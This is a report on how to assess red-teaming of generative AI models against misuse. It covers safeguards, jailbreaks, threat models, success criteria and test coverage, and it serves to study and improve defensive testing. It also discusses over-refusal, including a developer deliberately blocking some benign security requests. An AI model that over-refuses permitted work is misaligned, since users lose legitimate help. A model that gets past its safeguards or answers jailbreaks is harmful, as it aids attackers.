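# Criteria for assessing red-teaming of generative AI models to prevent misuse

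## What red-teaming is and what it can contribute to preventing misuse

Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing in which people, or programs they direct, act as attackers and look for ways to make a system do harm. Developers of generative AI models, which produce content such as text, images and code on request, use it to check whether someone could misuse a model, meaning deliberately use it to cause harm. Many red teams also test for harm that users do not intend, such as the harm a chatbot may do by giving a patient bad advice. Tests for misuse need testers who try to defeat the model's protections, because an attacker would try to do so and the patient would not.

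### Origins

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which the red team stood for the Soviet Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon set up formal red team units to challenge the assumptions in its own planning. Computer security had already adopted the practice. The National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified systems in the 1980s, and later teams also tested locks, badges and whether callers could deceive staff over the phone.

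Few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise until then. Majumdar and colleagues think that part of the practice was lost when AI adopted it, because AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a finished model and neglect the product around it and the decisions that led to it. This criticism is fair for misuse, since an attacker faces the whole product, including its filters, accounts and connected tools.

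The term entered US policy in October 2023, when the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually under controlled conditions and with the developers' help. Under the order, dedicated teams using adversarial methods do this "most often", and the flaws include discriminatory outputs and unforeseen behavior as well as the risk of misuse. As the Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out, this definition is broader than the usual one in security because it does not require an attack. A developer could have met it without anyone attempting misuse. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The White House returned to model testing in June 2026 with an order that relies on companies' voluntary cooperation, according to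 Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

### How developers protect a deployed model

A safeguard is any measure that stops users from getting harmful help. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* limits the term to technical interventions by developers. This report also includes account bans, because they block an attacker's access to the model.

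In a fictional example, a developer sells an assistant to the public and has decided that it must not help a novice carry out a large cyberattack. A novice asks it for help breaking into a hospital's network. An input filter, usually a smaller model that classifies text as permitted or forbidden, screens the message before the main model receives it. If the message passes, the next safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer has trained the main model to decline such requests. An output filter then screens the answer before it reaches the novice. Afterwards, monitoring software or staff check stored conversations for signs of abuse, and the developer can ban the account.

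The model, the filters around it and account bans fail in different ways, so a test of one is weak evidence about the others. Testers who work on the bare model learn nothing about the filters, and testers whose accounts are exempt from bans cannot tell how long a real attacker could continue before being banned. Drawing on their work at Microsoft, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that an attack that works on a model alone may not work against the product built on it. They also warn that a team that ignores the ordinary software around the model will probably miss important weaknesses.

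Safeguards against misuse can also block legitimate requests, which is known as over-refusal. In a 2026 post on its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited (ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems) to benign (debugging, installing patches). The two in between are dual use, meaning that a hired security tester and a criminal may send the same request. The company aims to block the riskier of these two. As a deliberate "safety margin", it also blocks a large fraction of the less risky one and some benign requests. An assistant that refused everything would pass every misuse test, so a red-team result means little without a figure for over-refusal.

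A jailbreak is an input or method that gets a model to answer a request its safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for a single question, while a universal jailbreak works for almost all harmful requests in a domain. Universal jailbreaks are far more useful to attackers, who may need help with many steps in a row. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

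Red-teaming also needs a judge, the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a harmful success. Judges can disagree about the same response. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers a request for fake news with an obviously joking headline and a note that it is false. A program that searches only for refusal phrases scores this as a successful attack, while a human reader may judge that it could not plausibly hurt anyone.

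### Benchmarks and capability tests

Safety benchmarks often appear in the same documents as red-teaming. A safety benchmark is a fixed list of prompts that testers give to every model in the same form. It takes little effort to repeat and is good for comparing models. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that it can only measure harms its writers had already defined. Existing benchmarks did not settle whether persuasive models could run scams, so their team was examining the question. Red-teaming takes much more human effort, and its findings can supply the prompts for the next benchmark.

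A capability test measures what a model can do when nothing restricts it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, lists capability tests, expert red-teaming of safeguards, and uplift studies separately. Uplift is the increase in the risk of harm that results from an AI system being available. In one of these uplift studies, non-experts who used advanced models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet.

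For the fictional assistant, a capability test shows whether the underlying model could plan a large cyberattack, and an uplift study shows whether a novice gets further with the model's help than with a search engine. Red-teaming of the safeguards shows whether the novice can get that help from the product on sale. A jailbreak may be embarrassing but matter little if the model has no dangerous skill, whereas preventing misuse of a highly skilled model depends mostly on the safeguards.

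### Three uses, and what each demands

A developer may run a red-team exercise to find failures that nobody has thought of. Such an exercise should be judged by how varied and serious the failures it finds are, and whether engineers can reproduce them. Testers should be free to drop a line of attack that leads nowhere and concentrate on one that looks promising. A single confirmed failure justifies the work, for example if testers discover that the fictional assistant's developer forgot to connect the output filter to one product feature.

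The same freedom is a defect when the goal is to measure how often or how easily safeguards fail. If testers concentrate on one weak spot, their success rate reflects that weak spot rather than the system as a whole. Measurement requires testing every system with the same harmful goals, budget and judge, and recording failed attempts. For example, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four leading models under identical conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed more than a hundredfold. For two of the models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

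That finding concerns the price of a bypass and does not guarantee that none exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. Both reports can be true, because a method can cost more than the tested budget or differ from the attacks the testers tried.

The most demanding use of red-teaming is to support a release decision. The developer needs to set a threshold for acceptable risk in advance, test the version that will be released, including its filters, and have some reason to think that the testers would have noticed a failure if there had been one. The results usually go into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives a worked example of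 a safety case for misuse safeguards.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that one harmful output, once testers have reproduced it, is strong evidence that the model can produce it. A test run with no harmful successes does little to rule out that the model can produce harmful output, however many prompts the testers used. It can still support a claim that failures are rare, if the test was large or sensitive enough for the rate in question.

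Red-teaming results can mislead when a developer runs an exercise for one purpose and cites it for another. Suppose experts spend a week testing the fictional assistant and find twelve bypasses, and the developer fixes them all. The exercise succeeded as a search for unknown failures, but it does not measure how often novices get past the safeguards or establish whether other bypasses exist.

### The Carnegie Mellon review

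In practice, the purpose of an exercise has often been hard to make out. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, set out to learn what people were doing under the name. The team, at Carnegie Mellon University, examined six exercises from public reports and news stories, and surveyed 104 research papers. The six cases had little in common:

| System tested | Organization | Who attacked it | Rounds | What became public |
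|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | Microsoft | Experts | Repeated | No specific examples |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | Experts | Repeated | Some examples |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Language models | One | Some examples |
| Claude 2 | Anthropic | Experts, on national security risks | One | No specific examples |
| Various models | DEF CON | People at the event | One | No specific examples |
| Claude 1 | Anthropic | Crowdworkers | One | A dataset of 38,961 attacks |

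Most goals were broad, such as uncovering "harmful" behavior. Broad goals did not always produce the wide search developers hoped for. Some crowdworkers with little time kept returning to one area where harmful outputs were easy to produce. Crowdworkers and visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Experts had few limits on time or computing power, and two of the reports mention six or seven months of red-teaming before release. None of the six reports gave the full cost.

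The research papers were no more uniform. Some assumed an attacker who can only type prompts, while others assumed one who can tamper with the training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms that nearly everyone rejects, such as leaked private data or phishing material. An assessor of the fictional assistant would have found little research on the relevant harms.

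All six exercises found problematic behavior, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Reports often left out what the developer had fixed, or whether the fix worked. Hence the paper's subtitle asks whether red-teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater is a display of safety measures that offer little protection. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming had revealed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to miss, and they wanted more of it, better organized. But they thought that offering it as a response to every safety concern verged on security theater.

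The evidence supports that narrower criticism. Six cases that reached the news are a small and uneven sample, and companies may do more in private, as the review acknowledges. There is also nothing wrong with releasing a model after red-teaming if the developer fixed the faults first, but outsiders could not tell whether this had happened. Even companies with experience of red-teaming asked the US standards agency, NIST, for more concrete guidance.

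### What has changed since 2024

Some of that guidance now exists. The UK AI Security Institute has published five principles for evaluating misuse safeguards, laid out as a step-by-step plan. Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks, while noting that the field has no agreed scale. Test findings also seem to affect releases more than they used to. Michigan Public reported that in April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos Preview model because the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. That decision was based on a finding about the model's capabilities rather than its safeguards.

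Definitions and disclosure have improved less. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers, collected in June 2025, and found that 23 gave no definition of harmfulness and only five developed their own. Feffer, who led the Carnegie Mellon review, examined a larger sample of 228 exercises and methods with Qian and colleagues in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026). They found that some reports still mention red-teaming without describing what the testers were told to do.

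The omission matters because instructions change results. In the same study, the team kept the attacking model and its method fixed, varied only the written instructions, and ran 22,500 attacks on five models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, while switching the target model shifted them by about 1.31. All the attacks were automated, and people may respond to wording differently. Still, a reader who does not know the instructions cannot tell how much of a result is due to the model.

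### Questions for an assessor

The 2024 review ended in a bank of questions for red teams, and Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST’s Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) sorts a similar set into those that belong before, during and after an exercise. For misuse, an assessor has to answer eight:

1. Who might misuse the system, for what, and with which skills, money, time and access, and what result would count as a failure?
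2. How much of the relevant range of harms, methods, users and product features did the testing reach?
3. Did the testers have the skill, the access and the incentives to find what a real attacker would find?
4. Who or what judged the responses, by which definition of harm, and can anyone compare the resulting success rate with another?
5. If the testers found nothing, how likely is it that they would have found a failure that was there?
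6. How much time, expertise and money does it take to get past the safeguards?
7. What did the developer change because of the findings, did anyone test the changes, and did the results bear on the decision to release?
8. What did the developer report, to whom, and could anyone outside the company check it?

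## Setting the threat, the requirement and the meaning of success

Before testing starts, the people who commission a red-team exercise need to write down who might attack the system, what the safeguards must prevent, what result would count as a failure and when testing will end. They begin with a threat model, which describes who might misuse the system, for what purpose, and with what skills, money, time and access. CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, regards the threat model as the core of the exercise because it determines what testers may try and how they should judge the system's behavior.

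CSET compares this with testing a bank vault. A bank worried about burglars may give its red team lockpicks and rope, while a bank worried about someone persuading an employee to open the vault may give its team personnel files. Lockpicks would be useless in the second test and might give the tester away. If the bank equips its team for the wrong threat and the vault stays locked, the bank gets a false sense of security.

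### Why criteria chosen afterwards are worth less

Suppose testers make 40 separate attempts to misuse the fictional assistant. In 12, the assistant explains in general terms how some kind of attack works. In three of those 12, it also supplies something a security professional would consider useful to an attacker. It never takes a tester through a whole attack. If nobody defined a successful attempt beforehand, the developer can truthfully report a failure rate of 30%, 7.5% or zero, and has an incentive to report zero.

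The same thing happens in research on jailbreaks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers can raise a success rate just by changing the rule for when an attack goal counts as achieved. Readers often cannot correct for this unless the researchers kept very detailed logs. The team had to run new experiments for its own case study because the existing logs were not enough.

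The criterion for success also affects what testers do, so even perfect logs would not solve the problem. A tester who thinks a general explanation counts as a success will stop after getting one. If the developer later decides that only a working plan counts, the old transcripts will contain few successes, partly because nobody kept trying to get a plan.

An open search for unknown failures does not need a fixed criterion, and Chouldechova and colleagues make an exception for red-teaming that aims only to produce examples. Testers in a more formal exercise will also find harms that nobody listed. The developer should report and fix these, but count them separately from the results under the original criterion.

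The developer also needs to decide in advance what it will do about a bad result. In 2023 the UK government said good practice for AI companies was to set risk thresholds beforehand, commit to specific mitigations at each one, and be prepared to pause development or deployment if those mitigations were not in place.

### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out a process for developers in five steps:

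1. State the requirements that the safeguards must meet, preferably with the threat actors and any assumptions.
2. List the planned safeguards. System safeguards, such as filters, stop people who have access from getting harmful help. Access safeguards, such as account bans, keep threat actors out altogether. Maintenance safeguards keep the other measures effective over time.
3. Document evidence that the safeguards work. This may come from red-teaming, fixed sets of prompts or automated attacks, and third parties should either gather some of it or assess what the developer gathered.
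4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are sufficient, and write a justification that outsiders can criticize.

The institute also offers a template of questions for developers, and its example safety case builds on the same principles. The fifth step depends heavily on the first, because a developer that never stated what the safeguards had to achieve has no standard for judging whether the evidence is sufficient.

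For the first step, developers can start from their usage policies. A typical policy forbids users from using the model for malicious cyberattacks, but testing the product cannot show whether users will obey. The institute suggests turning this rule into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. A tester who succeeds even once in using the model for such an attack then shows that the safeguards don't meet the requirement.

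However, "users" could include a foreign intelligence service, which few developers could honestly promise to stop, so it helps to name the actor and the assumptions. The fictional developer might limit its requirement to a novice who uses the public product, and assume that nobody has stolen the model. If a thief later puts a copy online, it will be clear from that assumption that the test results do not apply to the copy.

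### NIST's draft guideline

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1, 2025) describes the attacker in more detail. It is voluntary guidance and appears to have remained a draft. According to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the agency released the second public draft on January 15, 2025, and took comments until March 15. Part of the draft's stated basis is Executive Order 14110, which the Trump administration revoked days after the draft's release.

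NIST has since moved on to related subjects. It invited comments on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* until March 31, 2026. On November 24 it opened another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" apparently stands for super intelligence. A developer can still use AI 800-1 as advice but should not present it as a finished standard.

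Under the draft, the developer starts before training the model by looking at similar models already in use, forecasting what the new one will be able to do, and listing threat profiles. Each profile names an actor, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, the tasks in that chain that the model could help with, and the harm itself. One capability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal organization and a state might put a model that finds software vulnerabilities to different uses.

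The developer then estimates how likely and how severe each harm would be, given the tools the actor already has. The estimate focuses on the uplift the model provides beyond those tools, which NIST calls marginal risk. An answer that repeats what any search engine would return should therefore carry little weight, even if it sounds alarming.

For red-teaming, NIST recommends a predetermined goal, a measure of success, and a comparison of the team's expertise, resources and time with those of the threat actor. A team with fewer resources than the actor can receive extra access or an easier task to compensate. Attempting the real harm would often be dangerous or illegal, so testers need a substitute task. NIST specifies that the substitute should be at least as easy as the real task. Otherwise, testers might fail at the substitute when the actor would have succeeded at the real task.

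The British and American advice is compatible, and a developer would do well to use NIST's profiles to describe the threat and the institute's first step to turn it into a requirement. Both still involve guesswork, and NIST acknowledges that organizations may be unable to simulate a malicious actor's time, resources or specialized knowledge.

A list of threats covers only what its writers thought of. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) suggest compiling the list by asking experts in different fields, studying how people misused earlier technologies, reviewing existing lists of risks and considering what worries policymakers. For each misuse, they want researchers to define what would count as the system doing it. They accept that this threshold is a matter of judgment, and suggest a safety margin so that a system that comes close may count as having reached it.

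### A probabilistic threat model

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft propose a more formal way to specify a test, using a three-part probabilistic threat model that they define for jailbreaking.

The success criterion is a rule for deciding whether any response to any request is a harmful success. The team imagines an "oracle" that always applies the rule correctly. Where a company policy defines the harm, the oracle is like an expert who decides whether a response violates the policy. The judge in an actual test only approximates the oracle, and its errors can distort the results. A precise rule can still be a bad one. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of counting a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule consistently, but it has nothing to do with safety.

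The second part is a distribution of harmful goals. It specifies which requests matter and how much weight each kind should have. The test prompts are supposed to be a sample from this distribution.

The last part is the conditions of attack, which are the attacker's constraints, resources and information. For example, they specify whether the attacker can develop a method on the target system or must develop it on another model and hope it transfers. They should also specify the number of tries, since repeating a request can be enough to raise the success rate.

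In symbols, the threat model is *M* = (*s*, *D*, *C*), where *s* is the success criterion, *D* the distribution of goals and *C* the conditions. If the system gives response *R* to request *P*, then *s*(*R*; *P*) equals 1 for a harmful success and 0 for anything else. In the simplest case, the attacker sends each request once, unaltered, to a system *L*, whose response is *L*(*P*). The test then tries to estimate

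α = Pr[*s*(*L*(*P*); *P*) = 1], with *P* drawn from *D*.

α is the probability that a randomly drawn harmful request succeeds under the stated conditions. The success rate that testers observe is an estimate of α.

The choice of *D* can greatly change the result. Suppose the fictional assistant gives harmful help with half of all requests for deceptive emails, but with only 2% of requests to plan an attack on a hospital. If email requests make up 90% of *D* and planning requests the other 10%, α is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.02, or about 45%. If the proportions are reversed, α is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 7%. A developer that chooses the mix after seeing the results can therefore change α without changing the product.

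Nobody knows the true distribution of attackers' goals. Chouldechova and colleagues mention the harmful requests that users send to a deployed system as one defensible choice, but a new product has no such record, and people who plan large cyberattacks are rare in any record. An average is also a poor guide to catastrophic misuse, because a determined attacker looks for whatever works and keeps using it rather than drawing requests at random. For the fictional assistant, it therefore makes more sense to count each campaign as one trial than each request. A campaign is one continuous effort by a tester who adapts each attempt to the last.

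### Checking the test prompts

A good threat model is of little use if the prompts do not match it. In measurement theory, a test has content validity if its items represent what it is supposed to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the content validity of 160 "harmful" prompts that Chu and colleagues had written for a large comparison of jailbreak methods. The set had ten prompts for each of 16 categories of forbidden use, and the categories were based on major AI companies' policies.

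In the original study, between 31% and 52% of the prompts succeeded without any jailbreak, depending on the model. In a few categories, the figure was as high as 80% to 94%. These results were already grounds for suspicion, since either the models were remarkably unsafe or many of the prompts were harmless. One prompt in the adult content category was a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

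The team then compared each of the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's usage policy, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at specific demographic groups. They concluded that answering one prompt would clearly violate the policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would clearly not violate it.

Many of the prompts were flawed because they asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, without asking it to do so or giving the details it would need. When one prompt asked whether the model could produce campaign materials for various demographic groups, Meta's Llama 3 responded as if the prompt were about a marketing campaign and requested more information. Llama 3 refused the only prompt that clearly called for a violation.

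Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for this category on two OpenAI models, despite the company's explicit ban on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues call that conclusion misleading, and their audit supports them. The audit is small, they did the rating themselves, and they had to use the version of the policy that was probably in force at the time. Other raters might classify some prompts differently. Even so, a test of forbidden behavior should not consist mostly of borderline cases.

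Developers can avoid this problem with little effort. Before testing, someone who knows the subject should check whether a fully compliant answer to each prompt would breach the requirement. "Can you help me with hacking?" fails this check, because a model that replies "Yes, what do you need?" has not helped with an attack. The developer should also record which version of the policy it used, since OpenAI has changed its own several times.

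Comparing different kinds of harm requires similar care. Chouldechova and colleagues note that test writers rarely try to make prompts equally hard for a model to handle safely across categories. A model may therefore seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult content prompts were harder.

### Agreed and contested harms

Some of the borderline ratings resulted from poor wording, but others reflected uncertainty about the policy. OpenAI's policy also covered "facilitating" the banned activities, and people can reasonably disagree about whether general advice on campaigning counts as facilitating them. In the Carnegie Mellon review, Feffer and colleagues called harms with disputed definitions "dissentive risks".

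Nearly everyone agrees that an AI product should not help someone shut down a hospital. Disputes about such cases are mostly about a factual question, whether the answer would help the attacker. Security professionals can investigate this, and test it on a practice network if necessary. With hate speech, reviewers may agree on every fact about a response and still disagree about whether it is harmful.

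For contested harms, the developer has to say whose definition it is using and why. Chouldechova and colleagues warn, for example, against applying an American understanding of toxic speech to a system used in Britain. Having several reviewers rate each response independently and publishing how often they disagreed also helps. Developers should keep these results separate from those for agreed harms, because a combined success rate would depend on the choice of reviewers and could hide a serious cyber failure among hundreds of disputed ratings of offensive jokes.

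Even agreed harms include disputed cases, such as dual-use security requests. The developer of the fictional assistant needs to decide beforehand how to treat these, and to set limits on both over-refusal and harmful help.

### The fictional assistant's requirement

The developer could write the following specification. All the numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

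| Element | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Actor | One person with no professional experience in security who wants to cause serious disruption |
| Resources | 200 hours over three months, $2,000, up to five paid accounts and anything published online |
| Assumptions | The actor uses the public product, has no skilled accomplice and has not stolen the model |
| Harm | An attack that interrupts hospital care, or cuts off power or water to 10,000 people, for at least a day |
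| Requirement | The safeguards must prevent this actor from getting help that brings such an attack closer than free public tools would |
| Success criterion | Two independent experts agree that the assistant's answers would let the actor complete a stage of the attack that novices could not complete with public tools alone |
| Goals | 30 goals, spread across the stages of an attack, which experts have checked against the requirement |
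| Stopping rule | 30 campaigns of 40 hours each, one per goal; a single confirmed success means that this version fails |
| Limit on over-refusal | The assistant refuses no more than 5% of a fixed set of legitimate security requests |

Before red-teaming begins, the developer must have a group of novices attempt each stage of the attack on an isolated practice network, using only public tools, to find out where they get stuck. To meet the success criterion, testers then need to get the model's help with just one of those stages. This is easier than carrying out a whole attack, and NIST recommends that a substitute task be easier than the real one.

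The campaigns last 40 hours, although the actor has 200, on the assumption that experienced testers work faster than a novice. That assumption could be wrong, and writing it down lets an assessor challenge it.

The stopping rule is also partly arbitrary. Goldstein and Sastry observe that it is hard to tell when red-teaming has gone on long enough, and that a small exercise can give a company false assurance about misuses that the public later discovers. A fixed number of campaigns does not remove this difficulty, but it prevents the developer from stopping early because the results look good. If a campaign succeeds, the developer can fix the fault and try again, but must restart the count because the earlier campaigns tested a different version.

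Suppose the developer had written only that "the model should be safe". A tester gets the assistant to explain how ransomware gangs choose their victims, a topic that newspapers have covered at length. Under the full specification, this does not count as a success, because novices can already find the information. Under the vague version, a cautious reviewer could call it a failure by the model and a hurried reviewer could let it pass, and both judgments would be consistent with the requirement.

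The vague version also gives no guidance on what to conclude if a team of veteran hackers gets past the safeguards after six months of work. Under the full specification, the developer should take their finding seriously, but it does not breach a requirement about novices. The vague version refers only to "the model", which leaves out the filters and account bans, and it sets no limit on over-refusal. It also has no stopping rule, so the developer could end testing when the launch date arrived and declare it complete.

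## Judging whether the testing covered enough

The fictional developer now has a requirement and 30 goals, but a novice could pursue each goal in many ways. The novice might write in English or Hindi, type a question or upload a photograph, ask once or keep asking for a week. Coverage is how much of this space the testing reached. An assessor can break it down into seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What varies | A possible gap in tests of the fictional assistant |
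|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | The stage of an attack that the assistant helps with | Testers asked for deceptive emails but never for a plan |
| Family of attack | The weakness that a jailbreak exploits | Every attempt relied on persuasion |
| Type of user | Skill, persistence, free or paid account | Testers used free accounts, and paying users get a different model |
| Language | The language of the request and the answer | The input filter learned mostly from English examples |
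| Medium | Text, image, audio or video, going in or coming out | Nobody uploaded an image |
| Length of conversation | From one message to hundreds | Testers gave up after the first refusal |
| Product surface | Chat, programming interface, agent with tools, fine-tuning | The output filter protects only the chat window |

A programming interface lets a customer's software send requests to the model. An agent carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a web browser. Fine-tuning lets customers train the model further on their own examples, which may weaken its refusal training. The threat model determines which of these matter. The fictional developer does not offer fine-tuning, so it can leave it out of the testing and record why.

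### Gaps by medium and language

Text is the easiest medium to test, but a text-only test can miss misuse through images, audio and video. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a study in which the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, put false claims about US elections to six chatbots. All six declined to endorse the claims, even when the testers pressed. The center then asked AI tools for fake images, audio and video. Every tool it tested produced convincing fakes, including an official-looking government memo about millions of ineligible voters and a picture of an invented raid on a voter registration drive.

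The text part of the study tested whether a chatbot would agree with a falsehood, while the image part tested whether a tool would create fake evidence for one, so the two parts differ in more than medium. A stricter comparison would have used requests for the same fake memo as text and as an image. Still, a developer that ran only the text part would have recorded a perfect score for a product that makes fake election images on request.

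The center also found differences within a single product. In the first round, one version of ChatGPT refused to remove a watermark labeling a fake Homeland Security memo as fictional, while the fast version removed it on request. OpenAI had fixed this by October. A list of product surfaces should therefore include each speed setting and price tier, because each may give users a different model or different safeguards.

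Test results also go out of date. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, reran their spring tests on six image generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. In October, Meta AI produced an image of a fake executive order that it had refused to make in April. One product can also undo another's safeguard. Runway, a video and image tool, left the incriminating detail out of a picture of ballot tampering, but Google's Gemini restored it when the testers asked. Runway's developer could not have found this by testing Runway alone.

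Testing mainly in English leaves similar gaps. In *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) observe that most training and testing is in English. They cite JailBench, a benchmark built around Chinese categories of risk, which revealed serious weaknesses that English test sets had missed. A team that only translates its English prompts may not find such weaknesses, because the translations still reflect the original writers' idea of what is dangerous.

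Automated testing does not by itself ensure that a product is tested in enough languages. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents a model that writes attacks for any goal a user describes, but the model was not specifically trained or evaluated for languages other than English. A developer relying on such a tool could run thousands of attempts and learn little about how its product handles Hindi.

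### Building and weighting a coverage table

To build a coverage table, the developer lists the values of each dimension that matters and makes a cell for every combination. Each cell records how many attempts testers made, how many succeeded, which version they tested and when. These counts should come from the logs rather than the test plan, because instructions can steer testers away from whole areas. The developer should explain any empty cell, because readers of a summary can easily mistake an untested area for one where testers found nothing.

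In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a table of this kind for published attacks on language models. They used an AI model to extract attacks from 932 papers, sorted them into 24 cells (four targets by six techniques), and checked which cells three major benchmarks test. HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with 18 attack methods, covered four cells, two of them only partly. InjecAgent and AgentDojo each covered the same two other cells. Together the three benchmarks covered at most 6 of the 24 cells (25%), and three more benchmarks added none.

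The same benchmarks cover about 80% of the table if each cell is weighted by the number of attack types it contains, because they test the areas that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues rightly reject this weighting because it measures research attention rather than danger. Equal weighting is also a choice, though, and it gives full weight to five cells for which they found no published attack. It also counts an entire row of attacks that make an AI service slow or expensive to run. Those attacks have no bearing on whether the fictional assistant helps a novice attack a hospital. The row on obtaining harmful output matters most for misuse, and HarmBench covers four of its six cells.

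The fictional developer can take its weights from the threat model. In the invented extract below, people who know how criminals work have given each cell two scores from 1 to 3, one for how likely the novice is to try that combination and one for how much harm it would cause if it worked. The weight is the product of the two scores.

| Harmful help | Attack family | Surface | Language | Likelihood | Severity | Weight | Attempts | Successes |
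|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the attack | Persuasion | Chat | English | 3 | 3 | 9 | 34 | 0 |
| Planning the attack | Disguised wording | Agent | Hindi | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Deceptive emails | Persuasion | Chat | English | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Deceptive emails | Persuasion | Programming interface | Spanish | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 (account problem) | – |

The scores are rough, so a weight of 9 does not mean three times the danger of a weight of 3. They are good enough for deciding where to focus effort, provided the developer settles them before testing, as with the success criterion. A success in a low-weight cell still counts in full, because the experts may have misjudged what novices would try.

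The boundaries between cells need written definitions. When two people in the Palo Alto Networks study classified the same 115 attacks, they chose the same cell 86% of the time. Testers can't rely on attack names instead, because one well-known attack appeared in the papers under 29 different names. Without definitions, two testers may classify the same method under different families and make the coverage look wider than it was.

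### Breadth against depth

Suppose the 30 goals fall into six kinds of harmful help, one for each stage of an attack. With eight attack families, three surfaces and four languages, the table has 6 × 8 × 3 × 4 = 576 cells. Thirty long campaigns cannot cover every cell, so the developer adds 2,304 short, separate attempts, enough for four per cell.

If the safeguards hold in all four attempts in a cell, the developer has learned very little about that cell. When safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that they hold all four times is (1 − *p*)⁴, which is still 5% when *p* is about 53%. At 95% confidence, the failure rate could therefore be as high as about 53%.

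Pooling the results gives a much lower upper limit on the failure rate, but it can hide a single weak cell, which is all an attacker needs. If all 2,304 attempts are clean, the same calculation puts the average failure rate across the table at less than about 0.13%. A single cell in which the safeguards fail half the time would raise that average by less than 0.09 percentage points, and the sweep would find no failures in that cell about 6% of the time.

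The developer could spend the same 2,304 attempts differently:

| Plan | Cells tested | Attempts per cell | Failure rate still possible in a clean cell, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spread | 576 | 4 | 53% |
| Priority to the 36 cells with the highest weights | 36, and the other 540 | 34, and 2 | 8%, and 78% |
| Every pair of values at least once | 48 | 48 | 6% |
| Everything in one cell | 1 | 2,304 | 0.13% |

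With a fixed number of attempts, testing more cells leaves fewer attempts for each, and adding dimensions increases the number of cells. If the developer also distinguished text, image, audio and video, the table would have 2,304 cells and the testers could try each one once. For a threat as specific as the fictional novice, the priority plan seems the best of the four because it tests the cells most relevant to the threat model in useful depth and all the others at least briefly.

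The third plan uses pairwise coverage. The developer picks the 48 cells so that every attack family is tested at least once in every language, every language is tested on every surface, and so on for each pair of dimensions. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) applies this standard to benchmarks for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Its nine yes-or-no properties of an attack produce 512 combinations, too many to test exhaustively, so the researchers checked pairs of properties. Together, the benchmarks covered the individual properties broadly but left many combinations of the less common ones untested. The researchers also found that a large benchmark can be narrower than a small one with more varied scenarios.

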